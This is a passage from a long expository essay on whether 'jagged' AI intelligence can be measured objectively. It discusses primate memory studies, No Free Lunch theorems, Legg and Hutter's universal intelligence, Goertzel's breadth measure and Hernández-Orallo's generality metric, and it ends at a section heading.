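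Much of their case is a list of human limits that people rarely notice. Humans have far less working memory than machines, read and calculate slowly, can't do two things at once when both need concentration, and soon forget skills and facts they don't use. They can't sense electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering in place, talk to dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or inside the Earth's crust. Judging a language model by its performance in a desert without a power source would be as unfair, they argue, as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea.

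Some of these examples are about bodies more than minds. People can't hover because they have no wings, however intelligent they are. The limits on memory, arithmetic and attention are stronger evidence. So is their comparison of optical illusions with *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered in ways people can't see that cause an image-recognition program to mislabel them. Critics have cited such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Yet people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence, even though the mistake might look ridiculous to a mind that doesn't see the illusion.

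One ability may predict another better in people than in AI. The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence argues this, and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If human abilities were perfectly correlated, one set of scales would give every human a flat profile, so strong correlations would make humans a fairly smooth group by their own standards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that human abilities are so unified. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to perform a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. They also point out that even if performance on IQ puzzles does correlate with wider abilities in humans, that is a correlation within one species.

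But abilities could be highly correlated across people even if each person's abilities were very uneven in the same way. If everyone were far better at recognising faces than at mental arithmetic, but the people who were best at one were also best at the other, the two abilities would still be highly correlated. To compare this correlation in humans and models, researchers would need scores from many of each on the same tasks.

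### The chimpanzee who beat the students

Changing the scale may never alter which of two minds does better on a task, but practice can. The best-known example involves a chimpanzee called Ayumu. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that young chimpanzees could remember briefly shown numerals better than human adults. The chimpanzees were three mothers and their three young at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, who had all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen.

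The main comparison was among Ayumu (the best of the young chimpanzees), his mother Ai, and nine university students. After touching a white circle, each subject saw five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, scattered across the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. White squares then covered the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in the right order. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. 210 milliseconds is too short to look around the screen.

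Ayumu and the students both got about 80% correct at the longest exposure, according to National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task*. The students and Ai did worse as the exposure got shorter. At 210 milliseconds, they scored between 20% and 40%, according to Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge*. Ayumu still got about 79% at that speed.

These scores do share a unit, because the task stays the same and only the exposure time changes. Ayumu's raw scores were even across exposure times, while the students' were uneven. But Ayumu's scores would look jagged relative to the students', because he matched them at 650 milliseconds and was about 40 points or more ahead at 210.

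But the chimpanzees and the students hadn't practised equally. On the final test, each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials and each student did one. Cogsci.nl, citing the study's supplementary data, reports that Ayumu had also trained for four sessions a day, five or six days a week. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. The psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then gave two more people the same training. *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013) reports that these two scored 93% and 97% on the hardest version.

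Four trained people are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that humans can't do the task. The claim still spread widely. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins (2024) corrected his own 2012 blog post, which he had written without knowing that researchers had already answered the original study.

The result for longer lists is less certain. Matsuzawa later reported that Ayumu got about 80% right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online as a game, which about 170 people played. On five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's performance. But the researchers had picked out these players for their high scores, and the game was easier than the original because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. With nine numerals, the best player got only 18% right, and Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees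 were still ahead.

Their players hadn't practised as much as Ayumu, however. The median player completed 24 trials and the most persistent completed 3,382. If Ayumu's practice sessions had 50 trials each, like his test sessions, he would have passed that total in 17 days. Players got about 11 percentage points more numerals correct for every 1,000 trials they had already completed, although good players may simply have played more. This comparison doesn't show how well a person could do with eight numerals after training for as long as Ayumu did.

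Equal practice is also hard to define. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) compared the two species again on a task that required no memory. Ayumu and Ai came to the test booth on 630 days over three years and eight months, while the researchers deliberately gave the six human participants no special training. But those six had used numerals and touchscreens in their daily lives, whereas Ayumu first saw numerals in a laboratory at the age of four. Researchers could give both species the same number of trials, try to match their lifetime experience, or train each participant until it stops improving, and each method might produce a different winner. The same problem arises when researchers compare a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles with a person seeing one for the first time.

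It isn't even clear which ability Ayumu was using. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, argue that briefly holding a camera-like image isn't working memory, which involves keeping information in mind while acting on it. They cite a card-matching game in which chimpanzees did no better than chance with four pairs of abstract images, while people did much better than chance. From this and other experiments, they estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with about seven for adult humans. Even if Ayumu does have better snapshot memory than people for long lists, that is an advantage on one narrow task within what people loosely call memory.

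### Strange to each other, but not equally broad

Two minds can be equally strange to each other even when one can do far more kinds of things. The difference between a chess program's abilities and a person's is the same whichever one you start from, but the program can only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some AI systems are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't submit a valid chess move even if someone holds a board in front of its camera.

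This can be consistent with their view that every weighting of tasks is arbitrary, because different weightings can agree. If the bar is low, such as being able to play a legal game of chess, people can do everything the chess program can do and much more, so no weighting could make the program broader. If the bar is higher, such as beating a world champion, the program can do something that almost no human can. Someone could then call the program broader by giving that one task enormous weight, but few people would find that weighting plausible.

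*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, since they fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. That is right if generality means succeeding at every task. But a chess program also fails that standard, and the fact that both fail doesn't show that humans are as narrow as chess programs.

Language models are a harder case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call them "arguably still considerably narrower than humans", depending on how one divides up environments, domains and tasks. A model can take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people can do things with their hands that the model can't, so neither can do everything the other can, even if the standard for success is low. Someone could find the model broader by counting each programming language as a separate task and all manual work as one,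 or narrower by doing the reverse.

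## Could breadth be measured over all possible tasks?

Giving every possible task equal weight would spare a researcher from deciding how to count programming languages or manual skills, and from saying what is hard, but it may not distinguish between minds. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that, for a wide class of problems, every method gets the same overall score when all possible tasks count equally.

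### Counting every problem equally

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all methods that look for a good solution by trying one possibility after another perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens two boxes and wins by finding at least one coin. Ann always opens the first and second boxes, while Ben always opens the first and third.

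| Arrangements | Ann wins | Ben wins |
|---|---|---|
| The four in which the first two boxes match | 2 | 3 |
| The four in which the first two boxes differ | 4 | 3 |
| All eight | 6 | 6 |

Ben does better when the first two boxes match, because opening the second box tells Ann nothing new, but Ann does better when they differ, because one of her boxes must have a coin. They tie over all eight arrangements. A player who looks in the first box before choosing the next one also wins six times out of eight, because whatever the first box contains, each of the other two holds a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

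Wolpert and Macready proved this for any finite number of boxes and any finite set of contents. The result holds for any way of scoring the contents a method finds, as long as computing time doesn't count and no box counts twice. Even a program that always moves towards lower values is as good at finding the highest one, on average over all problems, as a program that moves towards higher values.

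The theorem also implies that every method that doesn't involve chance gets each possible score on the same number of problems as every other such method, like the six wins and two losses here, so the standard deviation of their scores is the same too. If jaggedness means the spread of raw scores over all possible problems, weighted equally, then all these methods are equally jagged.

The theorems don't settle the matter in favour of the no-fact claim. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) warns against reading them as advice to treat all problems as equally likely. How well a method performs depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. If whoever fills the boxes usually makes the first two match, then Ben's method is better, whatever anyone thinks about difficulty.

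According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003), when problems are equally likely, the tie occurs if and only if shuffling the contents among the boxes always produces another problem in the set. The four arrangements in which the first two boxes match fail this condition, because moving a lone coin from the third box to the second produces an arrangement outside the set. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are also unlikely to satisfy it. Methods can therefore differ on realistic problems, but Wolpert points out that knowing some problems are likelier than others doesn't show which method is better.

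Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for agents that earn rewards by acting in environments that respond to them. If each environment has a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one, and all environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent earns the same average reward. An environment's past behavior then gives no information about what it will do next, so agents have nothing to learn from it. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps an agent predict the future.

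### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who later both worked at Google DeepMind, had already proposed such a measure. Informally, they defined intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

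- π is the *agent*, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an *environment*, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
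- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

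The result, Υ(π), is the agent's *universal intelligence*. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They weighted environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, and 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

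Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment, and almost nothing elsewhere, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

The formula uses no human scores or human judgements of difficulty, so it is a serious candidate for the yardstick that would refute the no-fact claim. But it doesn't yet measure unevenness, because an agent that earns 0.5 in every environment gets the same total as one that earns 1 in environments with half of the weight and 0 in the others. A researcher could measure unevenness by using the same weights to calculate the spread of an agent's rewards.

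By that calculation, every possible agent would be jagged. In one environment, an agent gets full reward forever if it presses the left button first and none if it presses the right button first. In another, the buttons are swapped. An agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first press, so it can't reliably do well in both. This gives some support to Karpathy's remark that humans are jagged too, without measuring them against another mind. Agents could still differ in how jagged they are, because the spread depends on how much weight is given to the environments where each one fails.

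Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity should decide the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this definition of intelligence. Hibbard objects that the razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this formula are questions. He argues that longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. But the weights must add up to a finite total, so in an infinite list of environments the very long programs must eventually count for less and less. Longer programs also don't always pose harder questions. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with very complicated behaviour that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

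A more practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate universal intelligence. A measure of spread that used the same weights would also have to be approximated.

### Simple on which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter argued that this hardly matters, because any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching computers therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any environment, and they expected this number to be small for reasonable machines.

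However, a small difference in bits makes a large difference in weight, since ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Hibbard used this to describe a universal computer that strongly favours any chosen environment, such as chess. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" produces chess, and the programs for all other environments begin with a long row of zeros. The machine can still run everything an ordinary computer can. But chess has a weight of one half, and if the row has 21 zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than one in a million.

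Suppose Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess and nothing elsewhere, while a versatile learner earns 0.6 at chess and does well in many other environments. On Hibbard's machine, Deep Blue scores 0.45 and the learner about 0.30, so Deep Blue counts as more intelligent even though the formula and both agents' abilities are unchanged.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even the best possible agent can score near the bottom. (Hutter also co-developed the original measure.) The agent, AIXI, is an ideal that no real computer could run. By definition, it gets the highest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. When they give this environment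 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts it as close to the top of the ranking as one likes. They concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

This is strong evidence for the measurement claim, but these weightings are absurd, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The measure would still work if someone could say what makes a machine natural. They describe how Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that no stable weighting exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. The limit on translation length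 would also have to be very tight, because Leike and Hutter describe a rigged machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary computer's programs when the strength of the rigging is one part in a thousand.

Hibbard suggested using an ordinary programming language with operations on numbers, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He accepted that the definition of intelligence then rests on intuitions that people develop by using their minds in that world. The measure therefore depends on humans, but not on what they find difficult. In such a language, sorting a million numbers takes a few lines and recognising a face takes many more, though people find recognising a face far easier.

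Leike and Hutter proved that if two agents earn different rewards in at least one computable environment, no comparison between them comes out the same under every weighting of all such environments. Each agent does better than the other somewhere, because for either agent there is an environment that, once the two act differently, rewards that agent forever and gives the other nothing. The comparison between a person and a chess program, by contrast, comes out the same under every weighting when playing a legal game is enough.

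This fills a gap in the symmetry argument. Two minds must look uneven to each other only if each is better than the other at something, and any such pair meets that condition over all computable environments. Even a chess beginner beats a grandmaster in an environment that rewards the beginner's blunder. But hardly anyone would consider that worth being good at, and the argument holds without exception only because the set of all environments includes tasks that nobody has a reason to care about.

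### Breadth as entropy

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) replaced a single universal weighting with weights that the user chooses for each environment and goal. He wanted to describe the general intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combines some universality with some specialisation. He also proposed a separate measure of a system's generality, which is more relevant to jaggedness than a total score would be.

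In Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the name for this measure is *intellectual breadth*. It takes four steps:

1. For each context, meaning an environment, a goal and a period of time, divide the agent's expected reward by the computing resources that it uses.
2. Multiply the result by the weight of that context.
3. Divide by the total over all contexts, so that the results become shares that add up to 1.
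4. Calculate the *entropy* of the shares, which is high when they are spread evenly over many contexts and low when one context dominates. With shares p, the entropy in bits is −Σ p log₂ p.

If four families of tasks (chess, cookery, translation and carpentry) have equal weight, a generalist who is equally competent at all four has a share of 0.25 in each and an entropy of 2 bits. A chess specialist with a share of 0.97 in chess and 0.01 in each of the others has an entropy of only 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally strong skills, which is 4 for the generalist and about 1.2 for the specialist.

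Suppose someone divides chess into openings, middlegames, endgames and puzzles. The specialist is equally good at all four, and each gets a quarter of chess's original weight. The specialist's breadth rises to about 2.2 bits, more than the generalist had on the original list. The generalist's breadth also rises, to 2.5 bits, so the generalist still ranks higher. Dividing chess into six parts, perhaps by adding fast games and blindfold games, would reverse the order.

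| How the list treats chess | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 2.00 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Four parts | 2.50 bits | 2.18 bits |
| Six parts | 2.65 bits | 2.75 bits |

Neither player has learned or forgotten anything. Giving every item on the new list the same weight would prevent the reversal, because an agent with equal competence on every item would then always have the highest possible entropy. But six of the nine items are chess, so chess would carry two-thirds of the total weight instead of a quarter.

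Goertzel's measure of breadth still depends on what counts as a separate context, even if his contexts are individual environments and goals that nobody needs to group into families. If each of 1,024 starting positions in chess is a separate context, a program that plays them all equally well has a breadth of 10 bits, while a person with a hundred equally strong skills, each counted once, has a breadth of 6.6 bits.

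The measure also doesn't fit the everyday sense of breadth well. If the generalist becomes 97 times better at chess and stays the same at everything else, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, although the generalist can still do everything at least as well as before. Goertzel does say that breadth is largely separate from the level of ability, but the measure is closer to one of evenness, which is more useful for studying jaggedness than for deciding which agent can do more. Because the first step divides by resources, an agent that does two equally weighted tasks equally well, but needs 99 times as much computation for one of them, has a breadth of just 0.08 bits.

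### Two responses to the choice of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that all such measures will run into this kind of trouble. They imagine someone sorting every cognitive task into types, giving each type a weight, scoring a system on each, and combining the scores into one number. The combining rule could be sophisticated, for instance by giving a low overall score to any system that is very bad at something important. If this scoring method, "Model X", rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, they argue, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

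Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim goes beyond what Leike and Hutter proved. The theorems show that *some* weighting reverses the order of two agents, but that weighting may put 99.9% of the weight on one contrived environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel need the order to reverse between weightings that a sensible person might choose. Such reversals are easy to find when the agents have similar average scores. The person who scored 60 and 70 on two tasks and the model that scored 90 and 40 have the same average, so the model comes out ahead if the first task has more than half of the weight, and the person does if it has less.

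Sensible weightings of tasks reverse a comparison much more rarely when one system is far broader than the other. Similarly, economists measuring inflation have to choose a basket of goods, and one reasonable basket may show that prices rose by 2% while another shows 3%. But if almost every price has doubled, any reasonable basket will show a sharp rise. In the same way, a chess program can be narrower than a person under any weighting worth considering, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept, even if there is no single correct number for how much narrower.

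François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, also observes that somebody has to choose, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that researchers should openly choose a human standard. He wants a test that guides AI research towards "human-like general intelligence", and he thinks researchers who avoid explicit definitions end up relying on unexamined ones.

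Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's strength isn't evidence that it can learn other things, because its developers may have built in the knowledge or supplied an enormous number of practice games. With enough of either, he writes, developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account the range of tasks, what the system knew at the start, and how much experience it had.

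A fair comparison between a person and a machine then requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet designed ARC around an explicit list of assumptions as close as possible to what humans know innately. Someone who wants an AI system to work with people on human problems has good reason to prefer this starting point to a dolphin's. The choice is relative to a purpose, but it isn't arbitrary in the way a preference for Hibbard's chess machine would be.

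Limiting a measurement to tasks that people care about is different from using human difficulty as the yardstick. A hospital might care only about the tasks its staff do, and weight them by how many patients each one affects. It could then measure an AI system's error rate on each task without asking which tasks doctors find hard. The resulting profile would depend on human interests, but any gap between the system's error rates would exist whether or not doctors had the same gap. Chollet's choice of human starting knowledge favours people more, since they already have that knowledge and a machine has to acquire it. ARC's makers go further by selecting games that people can solve.

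### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, but this is "simply an illusion" because they can apprehend only the problems they can think of, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". He added that computers easily beat people at chess and that many animals are better than people at some tasks.

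Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A later Decoder article, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, quotes Hassabis as calling brains the most "exquisite and complex phenomena" known in the universe, and "in fact extremely general".

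LeCun said there are many mathematical arguments for his position, and a simple counting argument does support it. Consider rules that take the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and produce a single yes or no, as a doctor might when deciding whether a patient has a certain disease. There are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a rule can assign yes or no to each independently, so the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules take at least a million bits to describe, which is almost as long as listing the output for every case. People can't imagine such rules in any useful sense, and the rules they can learn are a tiny fraction of the total.

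But the same is true of every other learner. There is nothing to learn in a rule with no pattern, so a machine can master it only by storing every case. The counting argument therefore refutes the idea that humans are universal and supports the claim that they have gaps too. It doesn't show that humans are narrow compared with a chess program or a dolphin, since those are just as far from universal. LeCun's examples of chess and animals are better evidence about human gaps because they involve tasks that a machine or another animal can do.

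Hassabis's distinction preserves the ordinary sense of "general", in which a mind can be very general without being able to do everything. But calling the brain "extremely general" still requires a range of tasks and something to compare the brain with. If he means that people can learn far more kinds of things than any other animal, most sensible lists of tasks would probably support him. But the brain's complexity isn't enough to show that people are less jagged than AI systems, if that is what he means.

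A few months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They ask whether humans are truly general, and they reject artificial general intelligence as a goal. One of their objections, as summarised by The Decoder, is that a definition limited to what humans can do is by definition not general. They also object that some other definitions, including Hassabis's, are impossible to measure or inconsistent.

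In its place they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in gaps where humans are incapable. This drops the assumption that human abilities cover everything worth doing, but human performance is still the level to beat, and somebody has to choose the task weighting that "important" implies.

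## Can difficulty be read off the task, without asking who finds it hard?

Ranking tasks by difficulty might remove the need to give each one a weight. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates this with two calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator fails on numbers with too many digits, but people still consider it general for multiplication. Hardly anyone would say the same of a calculator that can multiply only even numbers. Both fail on infinitely many problems, but the ordinary calculator handles everything up to a size limit, whereas the other fails even on problems as small as 3 × 5.

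On this view, a general system has to do all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, which can be low. A jagged system fails at easy tasks and succeeds at harder ones. If researchers can calculate difficulty from the tasks themselves, they can look for this pattern in a machine without testing people.

### Why even scores can mislead

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, developed the idea into a full measure and applied it to people, animals and machines. They start with two imaginary agents that take the same six tasks, each containing four questions. Both agents answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly:

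- Agent A scores 50% on three tasks and 75% on the other three.
- Agent B gets full marks on three tasks, 75% on a fourth and zero on the remaining two.

Agent A's scores are far more even than Agent B's as measured by variance, which is 0.016 for Agent A and 0.203 for Agent B.

Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses that impression. Agent B answers the easy questions reliably and does much worse on the hard ones, like the ordinary calculator. Agent A is about equally unreliable at every level of difficulty. The questions also come from four subject areas, and Agent A gets every question in one of them wrong. Its scores look even only because each task mixes questions from different areas. If the researchers had grouped the questions by area instead, Agent A, too, would have scored zero on one task.

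High variance in scores can also reflect ordinary limits rather than unevenness. A system that completes every easy task and no hard ones has widely varying scores, though its performance is unsurprising.

### From a curve to a number

The measure needs a difficulty for each task, which can be intrinsic or extrinsic. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At each level of difficulty h, find the agent's success rate, ψ(h), which lies between 0 and 1. Plotting ψ(h) against h gives the *agent characteristic curve*.
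2. Find the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh. This is the agent's *capability*. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5.
3. Multiply the success rate at each level by the difficulty and add up the results: M = ∫h ψ(h) dh. Successes on hard tasks add more to M than successes on easy ones.
4. Calculate the *spread*, S = √(2M − Ψ²).
5. Divide one by the spread to get the agent's *generality*, 1/S.

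The average difficulty of the agent's successes is M/Ψ. If an agent solves everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it, this average is half the limit, or Ψ/2, so 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes at harder levels, which makes M larger.

The table below compares three agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. All three have a capability of 5.

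| Agent | M | 2M − Ψ² | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all of the easier half | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the harder half | 37.5 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Spread measures how much an agent fails at easier levels while succeeding at harder ones. Its square is twice the sum, over every pair of difficulty levels, of the agent's failure rate at the easier level times its success rate at the harder one. The first agent never fails at an easier level while succeeding at a harder one, so its sum is zero. The third agent does so in every pair with one level from each half. This is close to what people mean when they call a model jagged, except that a formula determines which tasks are easy.

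Adding more easy tasks to the test raises an agent's average score but not its capability, because each level of difficulty counts once however many tasks it contains. But somebody still has to choose the mix of tasks *within* each level, so ranking tasks by difficulty doesn't completely avoid the problem of weighting them. If half of the tasks at every level are chess problems, a chess program that solves all of these and nothing else has a 50% success rate at every level, so its spread is 5. If 90% of the tasks are chess problems, the same program's spread falls to 3.

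The program's spread would also be 3 if only 10% of the tasks were chess problems, because an agent with few successes can't spread them out much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use *normalised generality*, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare agents with different capabilities. It compares an agent's squared spread with that of an agent that has the same capability but succeeds equally often at every level, which gives a flat curve. An agent scores 1 if it solves everything up to a limit, 0 if its squared spread matches the flat curve's, and −1 if it solves only the hardest tasks. (The published formula takes the square root of a number that is negative for any agent with a smaller spread than the flat curve's, so one has to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign.) Taking the root makes small differences look bigger, so an agent with a normalised generality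 of 0.3 has a squared spread only 9% below the flat curve's.

### Letter series

In a letter-series problem, the solver has to supply the next or missing letter in a series such as a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated the difficulty of these problems with *Levin's Kt*, a measure of complexity. Each program that produces the series has a score, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Kt is the lowest score among all such programs. If a 10-bit program takes 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program takes 8, their scores are 20 and 18, so Kt is 18 unless another program has a lower score.

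Kt includes running time because it is meant to reflect the work of finding an answer. A machine that searched through all possible programs, giving shorter ones more time, would need roughly 2^Kt steps to find one that works, so each extra unit of Kt doubles the search. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt can always be computed in principle, because a program that has run for too long can no longer give the smallest total.

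The researchers compared 48 people with 12 programs. Several programs were deliberately naive, such as one that always answered "x", and had low capability. Two others, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability scores, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but failed simple ones that followed another. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human group in both capability and generality.

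This is evidence of jaggedness on a measure that uses no human scores. It also supports Karpathy's view that people are less spiky than machines, but only to a limited extent, because most of the programs were naive or specialised and none resembled a modern language model.

People's success also tended to fall as Kt rose, and their average normalised generality was 0.45. A formula about programs therefore partly predicted what people found hard, so to that extent human difficulty reflects the tasks and not only human minds.

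Kt still depends on human choices, though, because someone has to choose the reference machine, as with universal intelligence, and that machine may or may not have the order of the alphabet built in.

### Other tests of people and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also found a case where simple learning programs were, as a group, more general than people, although the two groups had similar capability. They analysed 140 experiments in which people and programs had to discover which actions earned rewards in small artificial environments. The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

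That comparison used one combined curve for each group, which can make a group look less general than its members. Suppose half the people solve everything up to difficulty 2 and the other half solve everything up to difficulty 8. Each person has a spread of zero, but their combined curve has a spread of 3. People probably differ from one another more than runs of a simple program do, so some of the programs' advantage may come from being more alike.

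Another comparison used data from an earlier study in which 1,472 people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks identified objects in distorted pictures. People and monkeys saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. The researchers based difficulty on four properties of the distortion. People had the highest generality, followed by one of the networks. People and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. This resembles the complaint that AI fails at easy things, although "easy" here means that the picture was only slightly distorted.

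The measure can also show unevenness in individual people. In one experiment, 496 participants each solved 23 mazes, choosing routes to collect as many dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as the maze's size, the density of dots and the number of steps required. About 13% of participants had a negative normalised generality, meaning that their successes tended to be on the harder mazes. The researchers suggest that these participants may have used strategies that worked only on some mazes, such as staying near the middle. With so few mazes per person, some of these results may be due to chance.

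Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that more capable agents weren't generally more uneven. They looked at 13 combinations of a test and a difficulty measure, seven of which used difficulty inferred from other agents' performance. Capability and normalised generality were positively correlated in ten of the 13, and the correlation was below −0.2 in only one.

### A jagged agent or a bad formula?

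In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from one it has met before, and the number of earlier smells keeps growing. The usual score is the number of correct choices in a row before the first mistake, minus one. This score makes sense if a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and fails beyond it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed results from ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells, using the number of smells as the measure of difficulty. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, and their average normalised generality was only 0.28. Their accuracy began to fall well before any supposed limit and kept falling slowly well after it.

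The rats sometimes fail with few smells to remember and succeed with many. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity in this task. The number of smells may therefore not be a good measure of how hard a trial is for a rat, though one could also conclude that the rats are jagged.

A low generality score can mean either that the agent is jagged or that the difficulty formula is bad. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a group's average generality as a sign of how well a difficulty measure explains the group's behaviour. If most agents do well on the tasks a formula rates as easy, then one agent's poor results on them probably reflect the agent rather than the formula.

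But this check depends on who is in the group, so the evidence for using a formula can depend on human performance even when the formula itself does not. On the letter series, the results of the 48 people suggest that Kt is a reasonable measure and that the two specialised programs are uneven. If the group had contained 48 programs like those and only two people, the same check might have led the researchers to reject Kt.

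A theoretical argument for the formula would avoid this problem. Kt has one, since it estimates how much computation it takes to find an answer by search. But the theory that remembering more smells should take more memory was also reasonable, and it fitted the results from rats badly.

### Several formulas for one task

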